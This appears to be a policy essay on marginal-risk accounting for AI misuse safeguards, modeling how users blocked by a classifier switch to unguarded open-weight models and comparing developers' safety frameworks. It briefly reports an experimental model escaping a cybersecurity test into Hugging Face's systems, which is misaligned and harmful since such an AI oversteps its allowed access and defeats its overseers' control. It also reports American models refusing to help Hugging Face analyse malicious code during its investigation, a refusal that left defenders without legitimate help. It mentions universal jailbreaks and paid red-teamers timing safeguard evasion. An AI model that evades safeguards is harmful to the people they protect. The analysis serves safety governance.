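# Marginal-risk accounting for AI safeguards when similar capabilities are already available

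## What does it mean to count only the risk a model adds?

Marginal-risk accounting assesses how much more harm people could do with an artificial intelligence (AI) model than they could if the model did not exist, or if its developer had made a different decision about it. It leaves out harm they could do anyway. The method became prominent in a dispute over models that anyone can download. Some AI companies now apply it to the safeguards on their own products, arguing that a safeguard reduces harm only to the extent that a malicious user cannot get the same help elsewhere.

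Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and the developer's classifier, a program that screens requests and answers, blocks the request. Another company has released a comparably capable model for anyone to download, and a hobbyist has retrained a copy so that it no longer refuses anything. How much harm the classifier prevents depends on what the user does next, which the developer does not see. If the user downloads the retrained copy and gets the same attack code that evening, the classifier has only delayed the attack by a few hours. If the user gives up, cannot get the copy to run, or gets worse code from it, the classifier has prevented some harm.

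The example is invented, but its elements are common. The downloadable product is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how malicious users can train such a model further to undo its safety training, or remove the code that prevents harmful uses. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The chatbot runs on a closed model, which users can reach only through services that its developer controls, so the developer can add a classifier and change it later.

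Absolute risk is the total expected harm. Marginal risk is the expected harm with a given model or decision minus the expected harm in a baseline, which is the stated situation without it. A figure for marginal risk therefore means little until the assessor names the baseline. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, list several in use: human performance on the same task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. They explain that the method is appealing partly because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which makes their absolute probability hard to estimate, but an assessor can sometimes make a meaningful comparison without it.

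A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects misuse of a model, such as training it to refuse, screening requests with a classifier, monitoring, banning accounts or limiting access. Its value is also a difference:

safeguard value = expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it

The downloadable alternatives exist on both sides of that subtraction. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the classifier stops a hundred users a year from getting attack code, but ninety of them then get equally good code from an open-weight model. If each of the hundred would have done the same amount of damage, the classifier prevents only the damage from ten users. The absolute risk from the other ninety remains.

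Assessors can seldom observe the harm itself, so they often measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a task with a model than with a stated alternative. An experimenter might give one group of volunteers a model and another group only the internet. Developers then tie their precautions to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such thresholds as the industry's usual way of deciding what risk to accept. Older safety engineering instead rates a hazard by severity and likelihood, and compares the risk before precautions with the risk that remains after them.

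### The 2024 framework

The debate over open-weight models peaked in 2023. A US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on their benefits and risks, and the European Union partly exempted them from its AI Act. Some researchers showed that open language models could produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Others replied that the same information was already on the internet. Both groups could be right, because the first was describing what a model could do and the second was describing what it added to what was already available.

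Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, tried to give the two camps a common procedure. ("Foundation models" are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses.) The 25 authors came from universities, companies and civil society. They built the procedure to judge one kind of decision, the open release of a model's weights, and they measured the added risk of deliberate misuse against closed models or against older technology such as web search. They took its structure from threat modeling, the practice in computer security of setting out who might attack a system and how. It has six steps:

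1. Name the threat: the kind of misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that someone is, since a lone hacker and a state have different methods and resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defenses, both technical (spam filters that catch phishing emails) and legal (laws against distributing child sexual abuse material).
4. Give evidence of what open models add to that risk, in view of those defenses. A model that repeats biology from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk.
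5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition, whether with new defenses or better versions of old ones. Open models may themselves be of use here.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in full and reached different answers. One was sexual imagery of real people, digitally altered without their consent. The harm predates open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. But open image models let people tailor a generator to one particular person, and people with no expertise could then use it. Closed developers could enforce restrictions that users of open models easily removed. Some prominent image models ran on a phone or laptop, so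 containing them was unrealistic, although action against the distribution of tailored versions was feasible. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed considerable marginal risk in this case.

The other case was the automated search for software vulnerabilities, where they judged the marginal risk low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search with open models, and attackers already had free tools for it. A closed developer would also struggle to tell an attacker's request from a security engineer's, so keeping a model closed gave less protection than it might seem. Defenders could use the same models to find and patch flaws first. The judgment depended on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defense would not shift dramatically as models improved.

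Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each of seven kinds of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four of the seven had nothing on the fourth step, the evidence of marginal risk itself. In the researchers' view, the studies were not necessarily flawed, but on their own they could not show that open models had made society less safe. The gaps also do not show that open models were harmless.

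That finding is out of date, since it describes the literature of February 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading example of an open model. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also report growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. The six steps have held up better than the verdicts, but they were never a complete rule for deciding on a release. The paper that proposed the framework notes that the framework does not weigh benefits against the added risk and cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of.

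### A baseline that moves

Other researchers soon took up the idea, and some saw problems with it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (June 2024) recommends using marginal risk for harms that AI worsens, such as cyberattacks, rather than for harms that AI creates. It also recommends expressing the increase as an absolute number rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. But the paper points out that the definition leaves open whether the baseline should include today's AI systems and, if so, whose. If each company also included in its baseline the systems it expected from its competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

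In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that marginal risk was the right test for greater openness. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk that releasing or deploying a model adds "counterfactually", compared with what would have happened if people had only the older models and other tools. They call the estimate complex and dependent on context. Their main warning is that small increases from successive releases can add up to a large increase in total risk, even if each one looked acceptable.

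Let R₀ be the risk before the first release and Rₙ the risk after the nth. If every assessor compares a new model with the world just before its release, the reported figures are R₁ − R₀, R₂ − R₁, and so on up to Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁. These add up to Rₙ − R₀, the whole rise since before the first release, but no single assessment contains that total. For example, if twenty releases each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster, each assessor reports half a point even though the chance has risen by ten points.

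The remedy depends on which baseline the assessor uses. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, for instance a world with only 2023-level technology, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. The ten points remain visible against the pre-AI baseline, but a model that merely matches a dangerous predecessor may score close to zero against the post-AI one. The paper also reports that developers' policies are inconsistent in stating which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a harder line on open-weight releases, calling it "bad risk management policy" for developers to justify each one by comparison with the last, a problem usually called risk creep.

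Comparing against the post-AI baseline is still valid. It shows only what this one decision changes, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to keep a classifier. It is a mistake to read the result as a measure of how dangerous the world has become.

### From open releases to closed safeguards

Kapoor and colleagues asked what risk an open model added to a world that already had closed ones. Developers of closed models have since reversed the comparison, asking what their own safeguards still prevent when an open or poorly guarded model exists. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organizations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. Safeguards take money and time, so a company may fairly ask why it should pay for one that leaves the world no safer. Whether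 a safeguard is redundant depends on conditions such as whether the blocked user knows of the other model and can easily switch to it.

The 2024 framework compares the risk of an open release with a baseline that includes closed models and their defenses. If closed developers weaken those defenses because open models exist, the next open release faces an easier comparison, and each side can cite the other as justification. The framework also requires more than evidence that a similar model is available, because that evidence covers only part of the existing risk. It doesn't show who the attackers are, which defenses they would still face, or how certain anyone can be that the two models are equally useful to them.

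Other industries also use relative standards, but often to set a minimum level of safety. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They concede a partial parallel in biosecurity, where regulators may see little added risk in one more laboratory working with a virus if several already do, although that research is under strict supervision that AI development lacks.

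European transport regulation has a rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated driving, treats GAMAB and GAME ("globally at least equivalent") as the same principle. French law uses the GAME form, which a decree of May 2003 imposed on urban rail systems such as trams and metros. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), by STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how to apply it. The aim is to keep safety from regressing, and the standard rises as good engineering practice improves.

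A tram builder may argue for a new system's safety by comparing it with an existing one, but only if the existing system has a good operating record and the state's inspectors have accepted it as a reference. The least safe tram in service would not qualify. The marginal-risk argument for AI, by contrast, uses a weakly guarded model as the reference.

STRMTG also bars builders from counting the lives a new tram line might save by drawing some passengers from the roads, where travel is more dangerous. Even a mediocre tram might reduce total deaths this way, and counting that gain would be allowed under marginal-risk accounting. STRMTG reasons that allowing it would inevitably lower the safety of future systems.

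## When would a rival's unguarded model make a safeguard pointless?

The case for dropping a safeguard is strongest when it is narrow. It should concern one capability, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack, and the people who would misuse that capability now. In that form it has six premises:

1. A misuse safeguard exists to reduce harm in the world as a whole, whichever company's model the harm comes through.
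2. If a blocked user gets equally good help elsewhere with no extra trouble, the safeguard has not reduced the harm that user does.
3. Another model gives equally good help with this capability, has no working safeguard, and is beyond the developer's power to withdraw.
4. Everyone the safeguard blocks knows about that other model, can use it just as easily, and will.
5. Nobody would do more harm with both models than with the other one alone.
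6. The safeguard has costs, including refusals to people who had a legitimate reason to ask.

Therefore the safeguard prevents no harm, and the developer should drop it and save the costs.

The advice to drop the safeguard depends on the first premise, which is a moral claim. Anthropic makes this claim in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, when it writes that for society "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Someone who believes a developer is responsible for the help its own product gives, whatever others offer, will reject the claim. Companies also tend to draw a milder conclusion. In *Updating our preparedness framework*, OpenAI says only that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

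The third premise can be close to true. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the research group SaferAI gave an open-weight model offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible weapons uses, and it refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The result shows that the open-weight model lacks this safeguard, but a model that refuses nothing may still do the tasks badly. It is more certain that the developer cannot withdraw the model. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist interviewed in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, argues that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep malicious people elsewhere from getting comparable ones.

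Hall also gives an example of the downsides. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. To investigate the attack, Hugging Face first turned to commercial American models, but they refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

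The fourth premise is the hardest to satisfy because it covers everyone the safeguard blocks. Stoica's point concerns people determined to obtain a capable model, who may be a minority of those who would misuse one they already had access to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese organizations Concordia AI and Z.AI, applies similar reasoning to open releases. Under the framework, a model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already "cheap and accessible elsewhere". An equivalent that is expensive or hard to reach would not meet that description.

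### The risk of the model and the value of its safeguards

People often confuse the marginal risk of offering a guarded model with the value of its safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) compares three situations, in which a developer does not offer its AI assistant, offers it without safeguards, or offers it with them. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system poses an acceptably low risk.) The marginal risk is the risk with the guarded model minus the risk if the developer offers nothing. Clymer and colleagues call this the assistant's uplift, and it bears on whether to offer the product. The safeguard value compares the guarded model with the unguarded one, so it bears on whether to keep the safeguards. A guarded model may add very little risk only because its safeguards work, so a low marginal risk does not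 by itself show that the developer can relax them.

### A simple formula

Suppose N people try to use a model for a harmful task, and each would succeed with probability p if the model had no safeguard. The expected number of successes without a safeguard is then Np.

Now add a safeguard that blocks a share b of these people. The remaining N(1 − b) get the help they wanted and produce N(1 − b)p successes. Of the Nb who are blocked, a share d, the switching rate, go on to try a substitute, and each of them succeeds with probability q. They produce Nbdq successes. The formula assumes that the rest give up and never succeed. With the safeguard, the expected number of successes is therefore

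N[(1 − b)p + bdq]

and subtracting this from Np leaves the number the safeguard prevents:

Nb(p − dq)

Suppose each person the safeguard blocks would otherwise have succeeded with probability p. If a blocked person switches to the rival's model with probability d, and then succeeds with probability q, their chance of success is dq on average. The safeguard is therefore pointless when dq equals p.

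The share b should count people who stay blocked, rather than requests the model refuses, because a user who is refused may still get through by rephrasing the request or finding a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. According to The Next Web, the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

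The table below uses made-up numbers. In every row, 1,000 people try, each would have a 2% chance of succeeding with the unguarded model, and the safeguard blocks 90% of them.

| Case | d | q | Successes without the safeguard | Successes with it | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker substitute, many give up | 0.60 | 1.5% | 20 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Nearly equal substitute, nearly all switch | 0.95 | 1.9% | 20 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
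| Equal substitute, all switch | 1.00 | 2.0% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

In the first row, the 900 blocked people would have had 18 successes. Those who switch to the substitute still have 8.1, so it removes 45% of the safeguard's protection. In general, it removes a fraction dq/p. In the second row, the substitute is 95% as good and 95% of people switch to it, so it removes about 90% of the protection (0.95 × 0.95) and leaves almost a tenth. Whether that tenth is worth keeping depends on how bad each success would be and on the safeguard's drawbacks.

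The first row also shows that a model's marginal risk can be much smaller than the value of its safeguard. Assume that if this model had never existed, the same 60% of the 1,000 people would have used the substitute and had 9 successes. Offering the guarded model raises that to 10.1, so its marginal risk is 1.1 successes. Removing the safeguard would raise the total to 20, so the safeguard's value is 9.9 successes. A developer who took the figure of 1.1 as evidence that the safeguard was unnecessary and removed it would almost double the number of successes.

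A safeguard can still be useful when a more dangerous substitute exists, provided that enough blocked users don't find the substitute. Williams and colleagues describe a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, does not know which model is the riskiest, and uses a better-known but less capable one. Suppose the lesser-known model would give a success rate of 3%, compared with 2% for the better-known one, but only half of the blocked users find it. The safeguard on the better-known model would still prevent 4.5 successes. If 80% found the lesser-known model, the safeguard would instead cause 3.6 additional successes by sending people to a more capable tool.

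### Who switches, and who joins in

The formula treats all 1,000 people as alike, which can make a safeguard look more useful than it is. People who switch are probably more capable than those who give up. In the first row, 540 of the 900 blocked people switch. If each switcher would have had a 3% chance of success with the guarded company's model, and each of the others a 0.5% chance, the average would still be 2%. With a substitute still three-quarters as good, the switchers would have about 12.2 successes, so the safeguard would prevent about 5.9 successes instead of 9.9.

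Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes a related distinction in a mathematical model of decisions about releasing AI models. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminal groups, look for substitutes when a developer restricts access, while opportunists mostly act when access is easy. Open release adds little for adversaries who are likely to have an equivalent by some date, but it gives opportunists almost the full benefit of the new capability if they have almost no chance of getting a substitute by then. A safeguard may therefore do little against sophisticated adversaries and still matter for opportunists, and a single average across both groups would hide this difference.

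The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards of an open-weight model. They may not need to, because a skilled team can remove them once and publish the result for anyone to download, as Tse and colleagues point out. Running the largest models still takes considerable computing power and expertise. Even so, a low switching rate among unskilled users this year does not reliably predict next year's rate.

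The formula also holds N fixed. If a company takes the safeguards off a popular product, people who would never have looked for a substitute may try something harmful because they already have the tool open. Suppose 200 extra people do so and succeed at the same 2% rate. That adds 4 successes, so the safeguard in the table's last row, which prevented nothing, now prevents 4. Even if every blocked user adopts a perfect substitute, then, a safeguard is pointless only if removing it would attract nobody new.

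### GovAI's three conditions

In an October 2025 brief, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organization in London, set out three conditions that would have to hold for misuse risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. They doubt all three, even though they assume that the two models are equally capable, so that q equals p.

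The first condition is that malicious users must know about the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues rate this "questionable", partly because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public. In the formula, awareness limits the switching rate, d. If only 70% of the blocked users know of an equally good substitute, d cannot exceed 0.7, and the safeguard in the example prevents at least 5.4 successes. The condition may have become easier to meet since the brief appeared. Hall cites a Mozilla report which found that seven of the ten most-used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Still, a person may have heard of a model without knowing that it would help with a particular attack.

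The second condition is that switching is easy and inexpensive. Williams and colleagues think this is probably true in most cases but rate it "questionable" as well, because models differ in how much computing power they need and how hard they are to connect to other software. Moving from a closed model to an open one could be relatively difficult or expensive. These obstacles lower d when they make people give up. They can also lower q, since a person who spends two weeks getting a model to run has less time for the attack.

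The third condition, that a malicious user gains nothing from having both models, gets the worst rating, "unlikely". Models have different strengths, which a user might combine. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that each person uses only one model. Replacing p with the success rate of someone who has both would account for it. If each model alone gives 2% and the pair gives 2.5%, the safeguard prevents 4.5 successes even though every blocked user switches to an equally good substitute.

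Williams and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning about how malicious users would behave, not on measurements, and they don't present the list as complete. The ratings are better read as a list of what a company would have to show before relaxing a safeguard than as evidence that the safeguard is valuable. If a company showed that one narrow group of skilled users knew about the rival's model and could easily switch to it, the company would have met two of the conditions for that group only.

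### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most obvious omission is severity. It counts successes, while Clymer and colleagues multiply the number of attempts and the chance of success by the expected damage of each success. If the substitute produces cruder attacks, a safeguard can reduce damage without reducing the number of successes. Severity also matters when little of the protection remains. Preventing 1.8 successes out of 20 may not justify a burdensome safeguard if each is a minor fraud, but it would justify a very burdensome one if each is an attack that kills thousands of people.

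The formula also allows only two outcomes, that a safeguard stops a person or that it doesn't, while Clymer and colleagues model the time a safeguard adds. Their model concerns novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. It starts from a curve that relates the weeks a novice spends on an attempt to the chance of success with an unguarded assistant. People hired to attack the safeguards then measure how long it takes to extract harmful answers despite them, and the model adds that time to the curve. For example, if ten weeks of work would have given a 2% chance and evading the safeguards takes five more weeks, a novice now needs fifteen weeks to reach 2%, and many will have stopped by then. Account bans add further time, which a separate group of testers estimates.

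This version shows more clearly how a substitute limits the benefit of stronger safeguards. Suppose a user can set up an equally good open-weight model in three days. A user who knows this will not try to evade the closed model's safeguards, whether that would take one week or ten. Strengthening them further helps only against people who don't know of the substitute or cannot run it. Clymer and colleagues do not explicitly include a rival's model, but it would raise a novice's chance of success in their scenario where the developer offers no assistant. They also assume a fixed number of attempts per year, as the simple formula does, and they describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

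The formula also leaves out detection. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' example logs suspicious requests, suspends and bans accounts, and has a person review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. If a user then switches to an open-weight model, the formula counts them as someone the safeguard failed to stop, but the authorities still have any report the developer made. But a refusal can send a user away before the developer has learned much, and nobody can monitor a model running on that user's own computer. A company could respond by relaxing a refusal while keeping its monitoring. The formula cannot be used to compare those options because it represents every kind of safeguard with a single number, b.

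Delay is harder to value. The formula gives no credit for a success that comes six months late, although defenders may have fixed the flaw by then. Commey's model includes time by giving each group a rate λ at which its members obtain an adequate substitute, whether by building it, stealing it, buying access or waiting for a competitor's release. If the rate is constant, the share that has one by time t is

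1 − e^(−λt)

Commey uses an illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries obtaining a substitute, which means an average wait of just over a year. About 21% would have a substitute after three months, 61% after one year and 85% after two. The same safeguard could therefore look valuable over three months but nearly useless over several years.

A delay helps only if someone uses it. In OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give those who protect computer systems a temporary advantage. Commey calculates when such a window would work, for the case where a developer gives selected defenders a model first and releases it to everyone later. The defenders must put their protections in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy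 at rate μ and the window lasts for time τ, the probability that they manage it is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

When defenders take two years on average and adversaries three months, a one-year window succeeds 11% of the time, and lengthening it hardly helps. Under Commey's baseline assumptions, defenders take about five months and adversaries about a year, and the same window succeeds about 70% of the time. A safeguard on a closed product similarly gives defenders time, so its value depends partly on how quickly they can use it.

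The argument for dropping restrictions is stronger because they can also delay defenders. Commey considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute. Withholding one more model does not change what the state can do but may deprive defenders of a useful tool, so it is justified only if the opportunistic misuse and lasting losses it prevents outweigh what the defenders lose. Hugging Face's trouble with the American models was a small example of such a loss to defenders.

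Commey also compares open-weight models released with and without default safeguards, assuming that sophisticated adversaries can always remove the safeguards. In the baseline case, the safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the benefit to defenders by 13%, and the safeguarded release is the better option. Releasing the model with minimal restrictions was the best of four policies in 6.8% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Commey chose the ranges of these assumptions and warns that the share is not a probability. Still, the comparison shows that a safeguard may be worth having even if it does nothing against the most capable attackers.

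The last omission is the rival's behavior, which the formula takes as given. That is reasonable for an open-weight model, since nobody can restore safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, but less so when the substitute is another company's closed model. Suppose that two companies offer equally good closed models, each blocks 90% of malicious users, and everyone blocked by one tries the other. Then 190 of the 1,000 people get help from one model or the other, which leads to 3.8 successes. If one company removes its safeguard, all 1,000 get help, the number of successes rises to 20, and the other company's safeguard prevents nothing. If the second company then removes its safeguard too, neither can reduce the harm by restoring its own alone, but restoring both would prevent 16.2 successes. Anthropic calls this kind of situation a collective action problem.

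A company considering whether to drop a safeguard also has to estimate d and q itself, and near the point where the safeguard becomes worthless, the answer is sensitive to small errors. In the table's second row, a true switching rate of 85% instead of 95% would almost double the number of successes prevented, from 1.8 to 3.5. The higher estimate favors dropping the safeguard, which saves the company money. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry about this incentive in an older clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had none. They think relying on the clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that the added risk was small "even when it wasn't".

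## What do developers' own rules say, and what do they compare with?

The clause that worried Williams and Freund was the second version of Anthropic's rule on what it may do when a competitor is careless. Anthropic has since written a third, and other developers have their own versions. These rules differ in what triggers them, what they permit, and what baseline they use, though few state the baseline clearly.

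### Anthropic's changing clause

The first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, referred to competitors' models only in an exception for an "extreme emergency". In Anthropic's example, which Williams and Freund cite, the company might loosen its own restrictions if a clearly bad actor were scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would itself help with the defense. A rival that only sold a chatbot with weak filters would have fallen far short of these conditions.

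The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. This applied even if the other developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was near. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk. Williams and Freund point out that the exception, which was in a footnote, made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. Many readers had nevertheless taken Anthropic's promise to pause as binding, and the company did not correct them.

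Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, is a complete rewrite. The older policy promised to bring the absolute risk from Anthropic's models down to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic now argues that this promise ignores a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for.

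This argument concerns what happens to a company that slows down, rather than whether blocked users switch to a substitute, so it could be sound even if no malicious user ever changed models. It is a weaker reason for dropping a classifier than for refusing to pause, because a company can usually run a classifier while it develops new models.

Anthropic's rewritten policy lists the measures it will take regardless of its competitors separately from those it recommends to the whole industry but will not adopt alone. The first list includes its safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers at least as robust as its first generation and vetting of customers who are exempt from them. A rival's unguarded model could have been grounds for weakening those classifiers under the 2024 clause, but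 it is not under the current text. Anthropic can still amend the policy, and it issued five versions between February and July 2026.

Williams and Freund say that, for more demanding measures, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors had none. Since the rewrite, they say, it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

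### What the current version requires

Anthropic's policy allows marginal risk analysis under certain conditions. Anthropic defines this as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The latest version in the policy's changelog is 3.4, dated July 8, 2026, and the changelog lists no change to the marginal risk provisions since February.

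Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, it must always acknowledge this in the reports, even if the model adds little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

Further duties begin when Anthropic decides that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. It must then publish:

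- what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits there are in keeping its existing models or developing more capable ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a report and then inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that helps choose its board. If marginal reasoning plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report.

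These conditions make it harder for a few executives to rely on a competitor's bad behavior without anyone else noticing, but they still leave a lot to judgment. Anthropic doesn't put a number on "high", and an argument can contribute to a decision without playing a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy and is also one of the two people who could approve the report alone if the argument's role were minor. Outside review is required only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need.

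The word "unavoidably" could exclude comparisons with a rival company's closed model, because the risk from that model may be avoidable if the rival would keep its safeguards as long as Anthropic kept its own. Comparisons with an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded would still count, since Anthropic cannot avoid that risk. Anthropic does not discuss the case of the closed model.

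Appendix A sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, again delaying if necessary. If a single competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

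All three commitments can only make safeguards stronger. The two that involve delay are narrow, however, because "highly capable" refers to the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic would reach that threshold if, for example, its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. A model could be very useful to someone planning a biological attack long before then. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

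### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI still has a clause that lets it lower safeguards. Section 4.3 of its *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, deals with a rival that produces a system with dangerous capabilities and does not protect it comparably. OpenAI may then reduce the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on four conditions:

1. It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
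2. It judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. It publicly acknowledges the change.
4. It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect. OpenAI can act only after confirming that a rival has crossed a threshold, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was about to cross one. Confirming this may be difficult if the rival's model is closed.

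The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is easy to meet when the rival's safeguards are weak. If the rival's model blocks nobody, OpenAI could weaken a safeguard from blocking 90% of malicious users to blocking 5% and still satisfy this requirement. The effective limit is therefore the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase. To judge that, OpenAI has to estimate how many blocked users would have switched to the rival's model and how well they would have done with it.

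The same condition could also allow a series of small reductions. If one developer relaxes a safeguard slightly and a second then relaxes its own to slightly stricter than the first's new level, each may accurately report that its own change made little difference. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, and public acknowledgment of each change at least lets outsiders track the total reduction.

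### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

Google DeepMind has no comparable list of conditions. In the 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it recommends some measures to the whole industry, because they would benefit society much less if other developers did not adopt them too. In the February 2025 version, DeepMind said its own adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This resembles Anthropic's collective-action argument, but DeepMind specified no trigger, approval procedure or duty to announce a decision. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether DeepMind had ever relied on this provision.

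In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta included the comparison in its definition of the highest risk level. That level was reserved for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario, where Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would stop developing such a model. A model that gave significant help without making the whole scenario possible belonged one level down, and Meta would not release it until the risk had been reduced.

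Read literally, the word "uniquely" favors the company that comes second. If two companies have models that could each enable the same attack, neither model enables it uniquely. The first company to develop such a model would have to stop, while the second could argue that the attack was already possible. The lower level limits this problem, because companies still should not release a model without safeguards if it gives significant uplift. But they also have to measure uplift against a baseline, and if the second company uses the first company's model as the baseline, its own release may again appear harmless.

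Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with existing tools instead of named rivals. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) has assessors consider how much a model adds to the tools and information already available, including open-weight models. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks at "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools. A capable open-weight model automatically raises the level of capability that either company counts as dangerous, so neither needs a special clause for lowering safeguards.

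Under OpenAI's approach, a company first decides that a model is dangerous, then has to explain publicly why it is relaxing a safeguard. If a company instead compares every new model with current tools, it may never call the model dangerous, and so would not have to explain anything publicly.

Developers can sign the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must set criteria for which risks they will accept, based largely on what a model can do, and must not go ahead with a model whose risks fall outside those criteria. The code does not make clear whether a signatory may call a risk acceptable because other companies' models already pose it.

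One part of the code does allow comparisons between models. A developer can assess a new model less thoroughly if it is at least as safe as a reference model. The reference model must have passed a full assessment or been on the market before the code appeared. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. This is closer to the French rule for trams than to OpenAI's clause, since a badly protected model should not qualify as the reference.

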